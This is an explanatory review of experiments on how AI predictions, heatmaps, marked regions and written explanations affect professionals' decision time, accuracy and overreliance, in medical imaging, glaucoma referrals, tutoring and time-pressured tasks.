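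Marks can save more time when the search is long. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, doctors watched videos from a swallowed camera. For 131 patients with suspected bleeding, boxes drawn by software cut the average reading time from 18.0 minutes to 14.1 and raised the share of relevant lesions found from 83% to 98%. Across all 249 videos, the software drew an average of 1,470 boxes per video, and 63% of them were false. Checking every box for one second would have taken more than 24 minutes, so the doctors must have dismissed most at a glance.

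### How software makes a heatmap

Most heatmaps explain a finished model by working backwards from its score. *Visual Interpretability Analysis of Deep CNNs Using an Adaptive Threshold* (2021) describes one common method, integrated gradients. The software starts with a blank image and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the real one. At each step, it calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Then

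- Contribution of a pixel = (final value − starting value) × average effect on the score along the way

Suppose a toy model multiplies the brightness of two pixels to get its score. If both go from 0 to 1, each has an average effect of 0.5, so each gets credit for half of the final score of 1. In a real image, the software colours every pixel by its contribution. Another common method, Grad-CAM, does a similar calculation on a coarse grid inside the network and produces smoother patches of colour. Both maps show which areas affected the score, but not what the model identified there.

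In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that screens photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. The model divides a photograph 512 pixels wide into overlapping squares 33 pixels wide. It scores each square for signs of disease without using the rest of the image, then averages the scores to reach its prediction. A penalty during training keeps most scores close to zero, so only a few squares stand out. The map of these scores is part of the calculation, so no explanation has to be added afterwards. In an ordinary network, a bright spot on the heatmap may depend partly on pixels elsewhere in the image.

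The marks were also more precise. About 94% of the squares the model highlighted contained a lesion that eye doctors had identified, compared with 66% for a standard heatmap method applied to an ordinary network. The model's overall accuracy was almost the same as the ordinary network's (90.6% compared with 91.4%), but its sensitivity was lower (71% compared with 77%). Djoumessi and colleagues warn that the explanations may be poor when lesions cover large parts of the retina.

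### Heatmaps and boxes on retinal photographs

In an early experiment, eye doctors took longer to grade images when they had an AI's grades, with or without a heatmap. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, had ten eye doctors grade 1,796 retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy unaided, with the AI's grades, or with the grades and a heatmap. The table shows accuracy for moderate or worse disease.

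| What the doctors saw | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Photograph and AI grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Photograph, AI grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the benefit came from the grades. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened had moderate or worse disease, showing the grades would help doctors find about 8 more of them, with about 5 more false alarms. Adding the heatmap would help doctors find one more, with another 5 false alarms, though differences this small could be due to chance. Heatmaps did make doctors less accurate on eyes without retinopathy, possibly because the method highlights whatever affected the score most, even when nothing is wrong.

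The grades consisted of a score for each level of severity, and reading them may have taken some of the extra time. The scores could also help by prompting doctors to look again. Sayres and Krause (2018), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, describe an eye with moderate disease that the AI scored as most likely healthy, but with some evidence of moderate disease. Two of the three doctors who graded it unaided called it healthy, while all three who saw the scores graded it correctly.

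Grading sped up during the experiment in all three conditions, most sharply with heatmaps. Part of the extra time with heatmaps was therefore probably spent learning to use an unfamiliar display, and a short experiment may overstate how much time heatmaps add in regular use.

*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) appears to report an earlier analysis of the same project, with nine doctors. Reading times again rose with assistance. On diseased eyes, doctors chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with AI grades and 61.5% with both grades and heatmaps. For most images, heatmaps added little benefit beyond the AI grades, but they helped when the AI was unsure about a diseased eye or the photograph was poor. A clinic might therefore lose less time by showing heatmaps only for those images.

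Six years later, Djoumessi and colleagues found that marked regions made grading faster. Six eye doctors judged sets of 60 photographs, first unaided, then with the AI's prediction and confidence, and then with the same information plus up to 12 boxes around the most suspicious areas. The last two columns show accuracy on healthy eyes and on eyes with mild disease, which is hard to spot.

| What the doctors saw | Time per image | Accuracy | Healthy eyes | Mild disease |
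|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 15.2 s | 61% | 57% | 48% |
| Photograph and prediction | 15.9 s | 76% | 84% | 62% |
| Photograph, prediction and boxes | 11.7 s | 79% | 82% | 73% |

The prediction accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. The time saved came from the boxes, which made doctors 26% faster than they were with the prediction alone. The small difference in overall accuracy between those two conditions could be due to chance.

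The difference in tasks may explain part of the conflict with the earlier experiment. Djoumessi and colleagues asked only whether the eye had any retinopathy, so one convincing lesion inside a box was enough to answer. Sayres and colleagues asked doctors to choose among five grades, which requires judging how much disease there is across the retina. Small boxes are also quicker to inspect than a heatmap spread over the image. In *Co-Annotator* (2026), a study of scans for another eye disease, doctors largely kept their accuracy but saved little time with highlighted areas on the screen. Trainees asked for two or three main points of interest instead.

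The time saving in the study by Djoumessi and colleagues may be partly due to practice, because they do not report randomising the order of the three tasks. Practice probably does not explain all of it, since the doctors did not get faster between the first task and the second. However, three of the six doctors co-wrote the paper and had earlier marked lesions on other photographs to help evaluate the model, so they may have been unusually quick to understand its boxes.

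The doctors were also faster with boxes than with the prediction alone on images the AI got wrong. Djoumessi and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on those images, but each set had only 15 of them. The six readers therefore made only 90 decisions per condition, too few to rule out a 10-percentage-point drop in accuracy.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a similar saving. Three radiologists read about 25% faster with heatmaps, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But they saw each scan first without a heatmap and then with one, so they might have been faster the second time anyway.

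### Factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested heatmaps on two groups of experienced staff. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In an online experiment, 113 American radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, and a random half of each group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

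| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | 10.71 s | 10.29 s |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI scores followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI scores overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

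Heatmaps made both the factory workers and the radiologists more accurate without measurably changing their speed, but the published test results imply that heatmaps could still have slowed either group by about 15%. Senoner and colleagues also excluded six workers and two radiologists who ran out of time, which removed some of the slowest people. When they repeated the factory task with inexperienced people recruited online, heatmaps again improved accuracy, and participants took about four and a half seconds per image with or without them.

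Everyone in these experiments worked with AI, so the results show the effect of adding a heatmap to a score, but not whether the heatmap or the score saves time compared with working without AI.

Factory workers with heatmaps overruled more of the AI's wrong scores than those without, while radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer. One possible reason is that a mark on a circuit board is easier to check. The workers had a picture of a faultless product beside each image, so they could compare the marked spot and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist who looks at a marked shadow on an X-ray may still be unsure what it is.

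The radiologists' average improved anyway because the AI was wrong on only about 5 of the 50 X-rays. With heatmaps, they read about 4.4 more X-rays correctly among the 45 that the AI got right, and about 0.3 fewer among the 5 that it got wrong. The drop of 0.3 is too small to show that heatmaps increased overreliance on the AI.

### Marked regions or similar cases

An AI assistant can explain a prediction by marking a region of the image or by showing examples of similar cases. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared the two in an experiment described in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. The 220 participants were physicians, 132 of them radiologists, and most were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI assistant, which was right on six and wrong on two.

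The physicians first studied the X-ray on their own. When they were ready, they saw the AI's diagnosis, a confidence figure and an explanation. For about half the physicians, the explanation was a set of boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the one they were reading. They could then accept, edit or reject the advice. The researchers timed only this second stage, so the times below leave out the first look at the X-ray.

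| | Similar case: time | Similar case: accuracy | Marked regions: time | Marked regions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 22.7 s | 85.3% | 19.0 s | 92.8% |
| AI wrong | 23.5 s | 26.1% | 19.6 s | 23.6% |

Marked regions reduced the time physicians spent on the advice by about 17% and made them more accurate when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, they were slightly less accurate with marked regions, but chance could easily explain that difference. The physicians did not rate either kind of explanation as more useful or feel more confident with either, so they may not have noticed the effect of the marked regions.

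Prinster and colleagues also measured what they call simple trust, or reliance without verification. They divided how closely a physician's diagnosis matched the advice by the time the physician spent considering it. Simple trust was higher with marked regions whether the advice was right or wrong. But a higher score may not mean that a physician checked less carefully. If two physicians fully agree with the advice, one after 20 seconds and the other after 25, the first scores 5% per second and the second 4%. The first may have had an explanation that took less time to read.

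No group received the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, so the experiment shows that marked regions were quicker to use than similar cases, but not that they save time over a plain prediction. Both explanations may have slowed physicians down, and comparing two whole X-rays may have slowed them more. The researchers also did not record physicians' own diagnoses before the advice appeared, so we can't tell from the low accuracy on wrong advice how much overreliance the explanations caused.

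### Is a quick yes efficient?

Agreeing with the advice more quickly can be a real gain in efficiency. A box narrows the question from "Is there pneumonia anywhere in this image?" to "Is this patch pneumonia?", which a physician can answer properly in less time. When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were both faster and more accurate than those shown similar cases. We would expect this if the boxes helped them find useful evidence sooner, rather than led them to accept less of it.

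On average, that benefit could easily outweigh the harm. If the accuracy figures are right, marked regions lead to higher accuracy than similar cases whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. Even if marked regions actually lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points when the AI is wrong, instead of 2.5, they would still be better overall with an AI that is right in more than about 57% of cases. But these comparisons treat every error as equally serious.

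The results for wrong advice suggest overreliance. When the advice was wrong, physicians spent about as long on it as on right advice, and gave the correct diagnosis less than a quarter of the time. If they had been checking the boxes effectively, they would probably have spent longer on wrong ones, or at least rejected most of them. Chien-Ming Huang, one of the study's senior authors, said that the quicker trust in marked regions could be a double-edged sword. But physicians shown similar cases instead of boxes did almost as badly on wrong advice, so the boxes may have added little to an existing problem.

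In the eye-tracking study, three radiologists used the same marks differently. One followed the boxes on 95% of X-rays. On correctly marked nodules, this reader took a median of 5 seconds and identified 99%, while the other two took 13 to 15 seconds and identified about 85%. On 24 X-rays where the boxes missed a nodule or marked a healthy area, the fast reader was right on 15 without boxes but only 4 with them. The slower readers were right on 19 and 17, both with and without boxes. With three readers this is only an illustration, but a test containing only correct boxes would have made the fastest and most reliant reader look like the best.

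Half of those 24 X-rays had a nodule but no box. A reader can check a box by looking inside it, but when there is no box, the reader has to search the image. The same paper describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers using AI looked longer at lesions, covered less of the breast and became more accurate. Searching this way is efficient if the software marks nearly everything important, but otherwise risky.

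Agreeing quickly with the AI would be safer if its heatmap looked different when it was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two AI models on 25,554 chest X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. On a set of findings that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the finding 58% of the time for one model and 38% for the other, compared with 89% for the radiologists.

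The researchers then tested whether the share of each heatmap that fell on the chest could help separate correct flags from false ones. It helped very little beyond what the model's confidence score already did. In the Vietnamese data, 57% of one model's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence scores reduced that to 42%, while keeping the half whose heatmaps fell most on the chest reduced it only to 50%. At the hospital where the model had been trained, choosing flags by their heatmaps slightly increased the percentage that were false.

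A heatmap in a plausible place is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is right. But Chapagai and colleagues used an automatic measure, and no radiologists looked at the maps. A radiologist can also judge whether the tissue under the mark looks diseased. This is a much better check than noticing that the mark is in a plausible place, but it takes longer.

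## Do written explanations cost time, and do they improve decisions?

People take longer to decide when an AI prediction comes with a written explanation, but experiments have found that explanations improve average accuracy little, if at all. Explanations tend to make people agree with the AI more often, which leads to better decisions when the prediction is right and worse ones when it is wrong.

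### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested written explanations on 85 medical students and doctors who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was right on 70% of them.

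The AI model had learned to write explanations by training on radiologists' reports. Its explanations linked the finding to visible signs, for example by giving the location and size of a hazy patch.

| What participants saw | Time per X-ray | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 36.0 s | – |
| Prediction and heatmap | 39.6 s | 3.6 s (10%) |
| Prediction and text | 42.8 s | 6.8 s (19%) |
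| Prediction, text and heatmap | 43.1 s | 7.1 s (20%) |

All the differences in time are statistically significant except the one between text alone and text with a heatmap. Practice is unlikely to explain them, because each participant used the four kinds of support in a random order. But everyone had AI throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether any version was faster than working without AI. Participants also had to rate how useful the explanations were, partly to make them engage with the explanations. Busy doctors might read them less closely and lose less time.

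Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They agreed with the AI on 67.3% of X-rays when it gave text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other kinds of support.

Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how factually correct each explanation was. The explanation and the prediction can each be right or wrong, so there are four possible combinations. For example, the text may accurately describe a hazy patch, but the prediction of pneumonia may be wrong.

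| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mostly correct | Gives a good reason to agree | Makes the error more believable |
| Explanation mostly incorrect | Casts doubt on a correct prediction | Helps to expose the error |

In the two helpful combinations (top left and bottom right), text with a heatmap made participants 6.3 points more accurate than the prediction alone. In the other two, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with a heatmap alone and by 3.9 points with text and a heatmap, though the 3.9-point drop could be due to chance.

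The quality of the explanation made less difference when participants saw only text. They tended to agree with the AI even if the text was poor, which helped them when the prediction was right. When the AI was wrong but its text was fairly accurate, they were 10 points more likely to agree with it than with no explanation. Some of these effects were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of combining text and heatmaps in the helpful cases remained.

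A doctor can't tell in advance whether an explanation will be helpful or misleading. Participants also spent about as long on X-rays with incorrect explanations as on those with correct ones. Similarly, wrong advice did not lead participants to look longer in the experiment by Prinster and colleagues.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. On average, they ranked text alone first and heatmaps last. They also thought the version with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the study had made the two equally accurate. A hospital that let its staff choose might therefore get the version that led to the most overreliance.

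### Lists of important features in glaucoma referrals

Explanations can take up time even when they aren't full sentences. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024) gave 87 optometrists the records of 20 patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, and asked whether each patient should see a specialist within three months, within three to twelve months, or not for now. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched whether and when the patient later had surgery.

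Each optometrist judged five patients unaided and five with each of three kinds of AI support. The first gave only a recommendation, and the second added the three measurements that had most influenced it, such as a thin layer of nerve fibres at the back of the eye. The third added a scorecard that showed the whole calculation. In one example, the patient started with 470 points and lost a total of 128 for five risk factors, leaving 342. Any score below 395 meant an urgent referral.

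| Support | Median time | Accuracy | Agreed with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 s | 51% | – |
| Recommendation only | 28 s | 58% | 77% |
| With three main features | 33 s | 60% | 92% |
| With scorecard | 33 s | 62% | 85% |

The recommendation alone saved 7 seconds, but adding either explanation reduced that saving by 5 seconds. All three kinds of AI support made the optometrists more accurate than working unaided, but the small differences between the three could be due to chance. The AI was right on 80% of these patients.

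The optometrists always did the unaided cases first, so practice may account for some of the 7 seconds. Practice can't easily account for the 5 seconds that explanations added, because the three kinds of AI support came in random order.

The rise in agreement with wrong advice, from 77% to 92%, is statistically significant but based on little data. Each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of support, so the number who agreed rose from about 67 to 80. Some would probably have made the same mistake unaided. The published averages imply that without explanations, the optometrists accepted only about 71% of correct recommendations, compared with 77% of wrong ones. The cases the AI got wrong may therefore have misled the optometrists too.

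A list of features may do little to expose such a mistake. The nerve fibre layer may really be thin in a patient who doesn't need surgery, so an optometrist who checks the list against the record will find it accurate. The list also didn't show how much each feature counted.

The fastest option was again not the favorite. More than half of the optometrists liked the scorecard best, and only 2% preferred the recommendation without an explanation.

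### Tutors and lay people

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people on a much quicker task. They judged whether short messages of praise from a tutor to a student were effective, for instance because the tutor recognised the student's effort. A language model supplied a prediction for each message, and 80% of its predictions were right. In some conditions it also gave a written reason, highlighted the relevant words, or did both.

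| Support | Tutors: time | Tutors: accuracy | Lay people: time | Lay people: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 s | 69.6% | 7.2 s | 71.4% |
| Prediction only | 5.9 s | 70.3% | 6.9 s | 74.2% |
| With written reason | 10.3 s | 72.6% | 11.9 s | 74.8% |
| With highlighted words | 11.1 s | 70.7% | 12.6 s | 76.2% |
| With reason and highlights | 11.9 s | 72.9% | 12.1 s | 76.8% |

Decisions took at least 70% longer with either kind of explanation than with the prediction alone, and neither kind had a significant effect on accuracy. The tutors were slightly quicker than the lay people in every condition, but none of the differences was significant. After the researchers removed extreme times, the analysis seems to have covered only about 58 of the 95 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference between the groups.

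Written reasons made tutors more likely to follow the predictions, whether right or wrong. When the prediction was wrong, tutors gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time without a reason and 75% of the time with one. When the prediction was right, adding a reason reduced the share of tutors who answered wrongly from 21% to 16%. Highlights had no significant effect on either rate.

For tutors, then, a written reason was worth about 5 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was right and cost 9 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right on a share *p* of cases, then

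- Change in accuracy = 5 × *p* − 9 × (1 − *p*)

The gain is positive when *p* is above 64%. With an AI that is right on 80% of cases, the formula gives a gain of about 2 percentage points, which is roughly what the tutors achieved. Even if that gain is real, it is small for the time it takes. Reading the reasons for 100 messages would take a tutor more than seven extra minutes and correct about two judgements. A tutor who accepted every prediction would be right on 80 of the 100, compared with about 73 for one who read the reasons.

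### When people read explanations

Experiments with lay people help explain where the extra time goes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's prediction, with or without an explanation, and made a final decision. The explanations showed which facts about the student had mattered most to the prediction, as coloured highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or text.

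Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long to make their final decision with highlights, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. All three were meant to convey the same kind of information, so much of the difference probably comes from how long each format takes to read. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers tested charts and text in a later round with a different AI model. Agreement also affected time. When the AI agreed with people's first answer, they took 54% as long over the final decision as when it disagreed.

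Many participants did not read the explanations closely. In the later round, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. However, the AI had agreed with the person's first answer in all of these trials, so there was little reason to read on, and the researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well.

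When the AI disagreed with participants, text explanations multiplied their odds of switching to its answer by 6.5 and charts by 4.9, while highlights had no clear effect. But text did not help everyone switch at the right times. Among participants with no previous experience of AI, 77% of those who saw text switched when the AI was right, and 73% switched when it was wrong. Those with experience were more selective, with 51% switching when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

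More persuasive writing doesn't seem to solve this problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 lay people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

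None of the explanations measurably changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. They found out after every decision whether they had been right, so a lack of feedback can't explain why they didn't become more selective about when to follow the AI. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive seemed to reduce this extra reliance somewhat, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

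Decisions were slowest with extremely persuasive explanations. The explanations appeared word by word, and the timer started only once the full text was on the screen. The recorded times therefore leave out much of the reading and understate how much time explanations add.

Explanations can improve accuracy even if people don't become better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices. Written explanations made their decisions more accurate by making them follow the AI more, which helped because the AI was right in 75% of cases.

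Professionals may be harder to mislead than lay people, but they can still be misled. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations increased overreliance among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which dermatology physicians had the right answer and a language model then gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the model's cited sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

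### The pooled effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks in which people choose from a fixed set of answers. AI predictions with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, but by only 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with AI predictions alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction.

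The tutors' accuracy with predictions alone had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is about 1.2 points, or about 12 more correct decisions in every 1,000.

Even this may be too high, because weaker studies reported larger effects.

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
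| High | 0.28 |

The differences between these groups are statistically significant. The effect in the low-risk studies could be due to chance. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimates were 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, 0.07 for those that give similar examples, and −0.02 for those that describe what would change the AI's prediction. The last two are imprecise, so one type could still be moderately better than another. Haag grouped explanations by the information they give, so Spillner and colleagues' highlights, charts and text would all count as the first type, although people spent very different amounts of time on them.

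Haag's review does not cover decision time, and it excludes experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support. The studies of X-rays, glaucoma and tutoring all had that design, so the review is largely separate evidence. Both sets of evidence suggest that any average gain in accuracy is small.

If written explanations add 7 seconds to each case, as they did for chest X-rays, 1,000 cases take almost two hours longer. If accuracy rises by 1.2 percentage points, that is roughly ten extra minutes of reading for each error avoided. With the estimate from the low-risk studies, it is about 18 minutes, and the true gain could be zero. Ten minutes is a reasonable amount of time to spend to catch a cancer, but a clinic might prevent more errors by using that time for a second opinion.

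The evidence does not support adding written explanations to every prediction in the hope that slower decisions will be better. Extra time helps if people use it to gather evidence about the case, but an explanation often repeats what is already in the image or the record. It might take less time to show the prediction first and let people open the explanation when they disagree. Spillner and colleagues plan to study systems that let users choose whether to see an explanation.

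## What happens when professionals are short of time?

In most of the experiments described so far, people could take as long as they liked over each case. Doctors in an emergency room can't. Time pressure could make AI more helpful, because people who hurry usually make more mistakes that a good prediction could correct. But they also have less time to check the prediction, so they may miss more of its errors.

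Professionals who are short of time may never look at an AI tool's output. *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI*, a systematic review, describes hospital physicians who were too busy with patients' immediate needs to respond to a tool's alerts about those patients' risk of dying within a year.

### Puzzles against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on people recruited online in the United States, not on doctors. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. Some rules produced a further symptom, which participants had to use in another rule. The best medicine earned full marks, a second one that also fitted the rules earned half, and the others earned nothing.

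The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have scored 70% on its own. It also gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules.

In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, and the researchers randomly chose who would see timers. One timer counted down the whole session. The other allowed 60 seconds per alien and turned red at zero, but participants could keep working. Some participants got no AI advice, some saw it with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, and some had a random mix of the three. Overreliance here includes copying a second-best recommendation as well as a wrong one.

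| Support | No timers: time | Score | Overreliance | Timers: time | Score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 s | 66% | – | 44 s | 51% | – |
| AI shown first | 76 s | 77% | 41% | 41 s | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 s | 79% | 36% | 55 s | 76% | 44% |
| Random mix | 76 s | 73% | 50% | 54 s | 73% | 44% |

Timers cut the time people without AI took by about half and lowered their scores by 15 points. Among people who saw the AI's advice first, timers cut the time almost as much but lowered scores by only 3 points. The advice therefore raised scores by 11 points without timers and 23 points with them, although the groups without AI were small and the difference between those gains could be due to chance.

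Overreliance among people who saw the advice first rose from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant increase. Their scores probably held up partly because half of the poor recommendations were second-best medicines, which earned half marks.

Without timers, participants took 3 seconds longer per alien when they answered before seeing the AI's advice than when they saw the advice first. With timers, the difference was 14 seconds. At those speeds, a hurried participant would treat about 22 aliens in 20 minutes when answering first, compared with 29 when seeing the advice first. Overreliance was 15 points lower when participants answered first, but the 2-point difference in scores could be due to chance.

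In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once they had worked with timers, they kept working quickly in blocks without them, and overreliance on AI did not measurably differ between the two. If doctors behave similarly, habits from a busy shift could carry over into a quiet one.

### People prone to overreliance

Swaroop and colleagues also split the participants in half by how often they overrelied on the AI. Only the half that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. Some of the gap between the halves is built into the comparison, because people who copy the AI's mistakes lose marks for them. But the habit was fairly stable. When the researchers split people by how often they overrelied in the first ten minutes, much the same pattern appeared in the second ten.

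The more reliant and less reliant halves also seemed to need different support. Among hurried people who received the random mix, the more reliant half scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. The less reliant half were usually faster with the advice first and about as accurate either way.

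Each half contained only about 23 people, and this analysis was exploratory. Participants' earlier answers to personality questions barely predicted who would rely too much on the AI, so software that adapts to its users would probably have to learn from their decisions.

### Slowing people down on purpose

Asking for an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick judgements to make people think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it alongside two others: a 30-second wait for the AI's advice, and a button people had to click to see the advice. The 199 participants, again recruited online, looked at photographs of meals, chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate, and then picked a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals.

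| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same wrong choice as the AI | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance but did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the published averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people using it with forcing functions still did much worse than people who had no AI.

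Waiting 30 seconds for advice on each of 100 cases would take 50 minutes. Participants also found the forcing functions more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, the forcing functions mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Taking longer to decide may make people more sceptical of all advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who deliberated longer resisted wrong advice better but also rejected more correct advice. The researchers did not control how long people took, so harder cases or more doubtful participants could explain part of the pattern.

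### Answering first in professional work

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the answer-first method on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses.

| | AI shown first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per X-ray | 189 s | 191 s |
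| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

The average times were almost identical, but individual radiologists' averages ranged from about one minute to over six. With so few radiologists, the study could have missed a difference of more than a minute. They also had no deadline. In the alien experiment too, answering first added little time when there were no timers, and the drawback appeared only when people were hurrying.

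The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice rarely used it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. The AI alone was right on 94% of findings, so they ignored much advice that would have helped them. They rated the advice less useful than the other group did.

Letting people choose whether to see the advice can have a similar result. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), people who had legal or administrative training and worked in legal jobs checked statements against confidentiality agreements. They had seven minutes per statement and could open the AI's prediction after a delay. When opening it was optional, they did so in only 55% to 63% of cases.

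In every version of the task, people working with the AI scored at least 9.5 points below the AI alone on F1, a 100-point measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The main experiment had no group working without the AI, so it can't show whether the AI's predictions made people faster.

### Emergency decisions about injured children

In an emergency, AI software may receive information no earlier than the medical team does, whereas it can analyse an X-ray before the radiologist opens it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested decision support under these emergency conditions with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians trained in trauma care. They excluded one participant from the analysis, who had trouble playing the study's videos, leaving 34.

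The clinicians judged 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. For each, they listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. In three cases, they had no AI. In three others, a display summarised the information as it came in and highlighted abnormal results. In the remaining six, the same display also gave recommendations once the report had ended. The researchers made a quarter of these recommendations wrong.

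| Support | Accuracy of answers settled during the report | Accuracy of answers settled after it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Summary only | 55% | 65% |
| Summary and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with AI recommendations as without AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.7). The summary alone had no clear effect on those odds. Neither kind of support measurably changed how long clinicians took to decide.

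The recommendations often arrived too late to affect the decision. In about half of all decisions, clinicians chose an answer before hearing the physical examination findings.

| What clinicians did | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the case before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Had already answered, and kept that answer | 139 | 55 |
| Changed their answer to match it | 15 | 2 |
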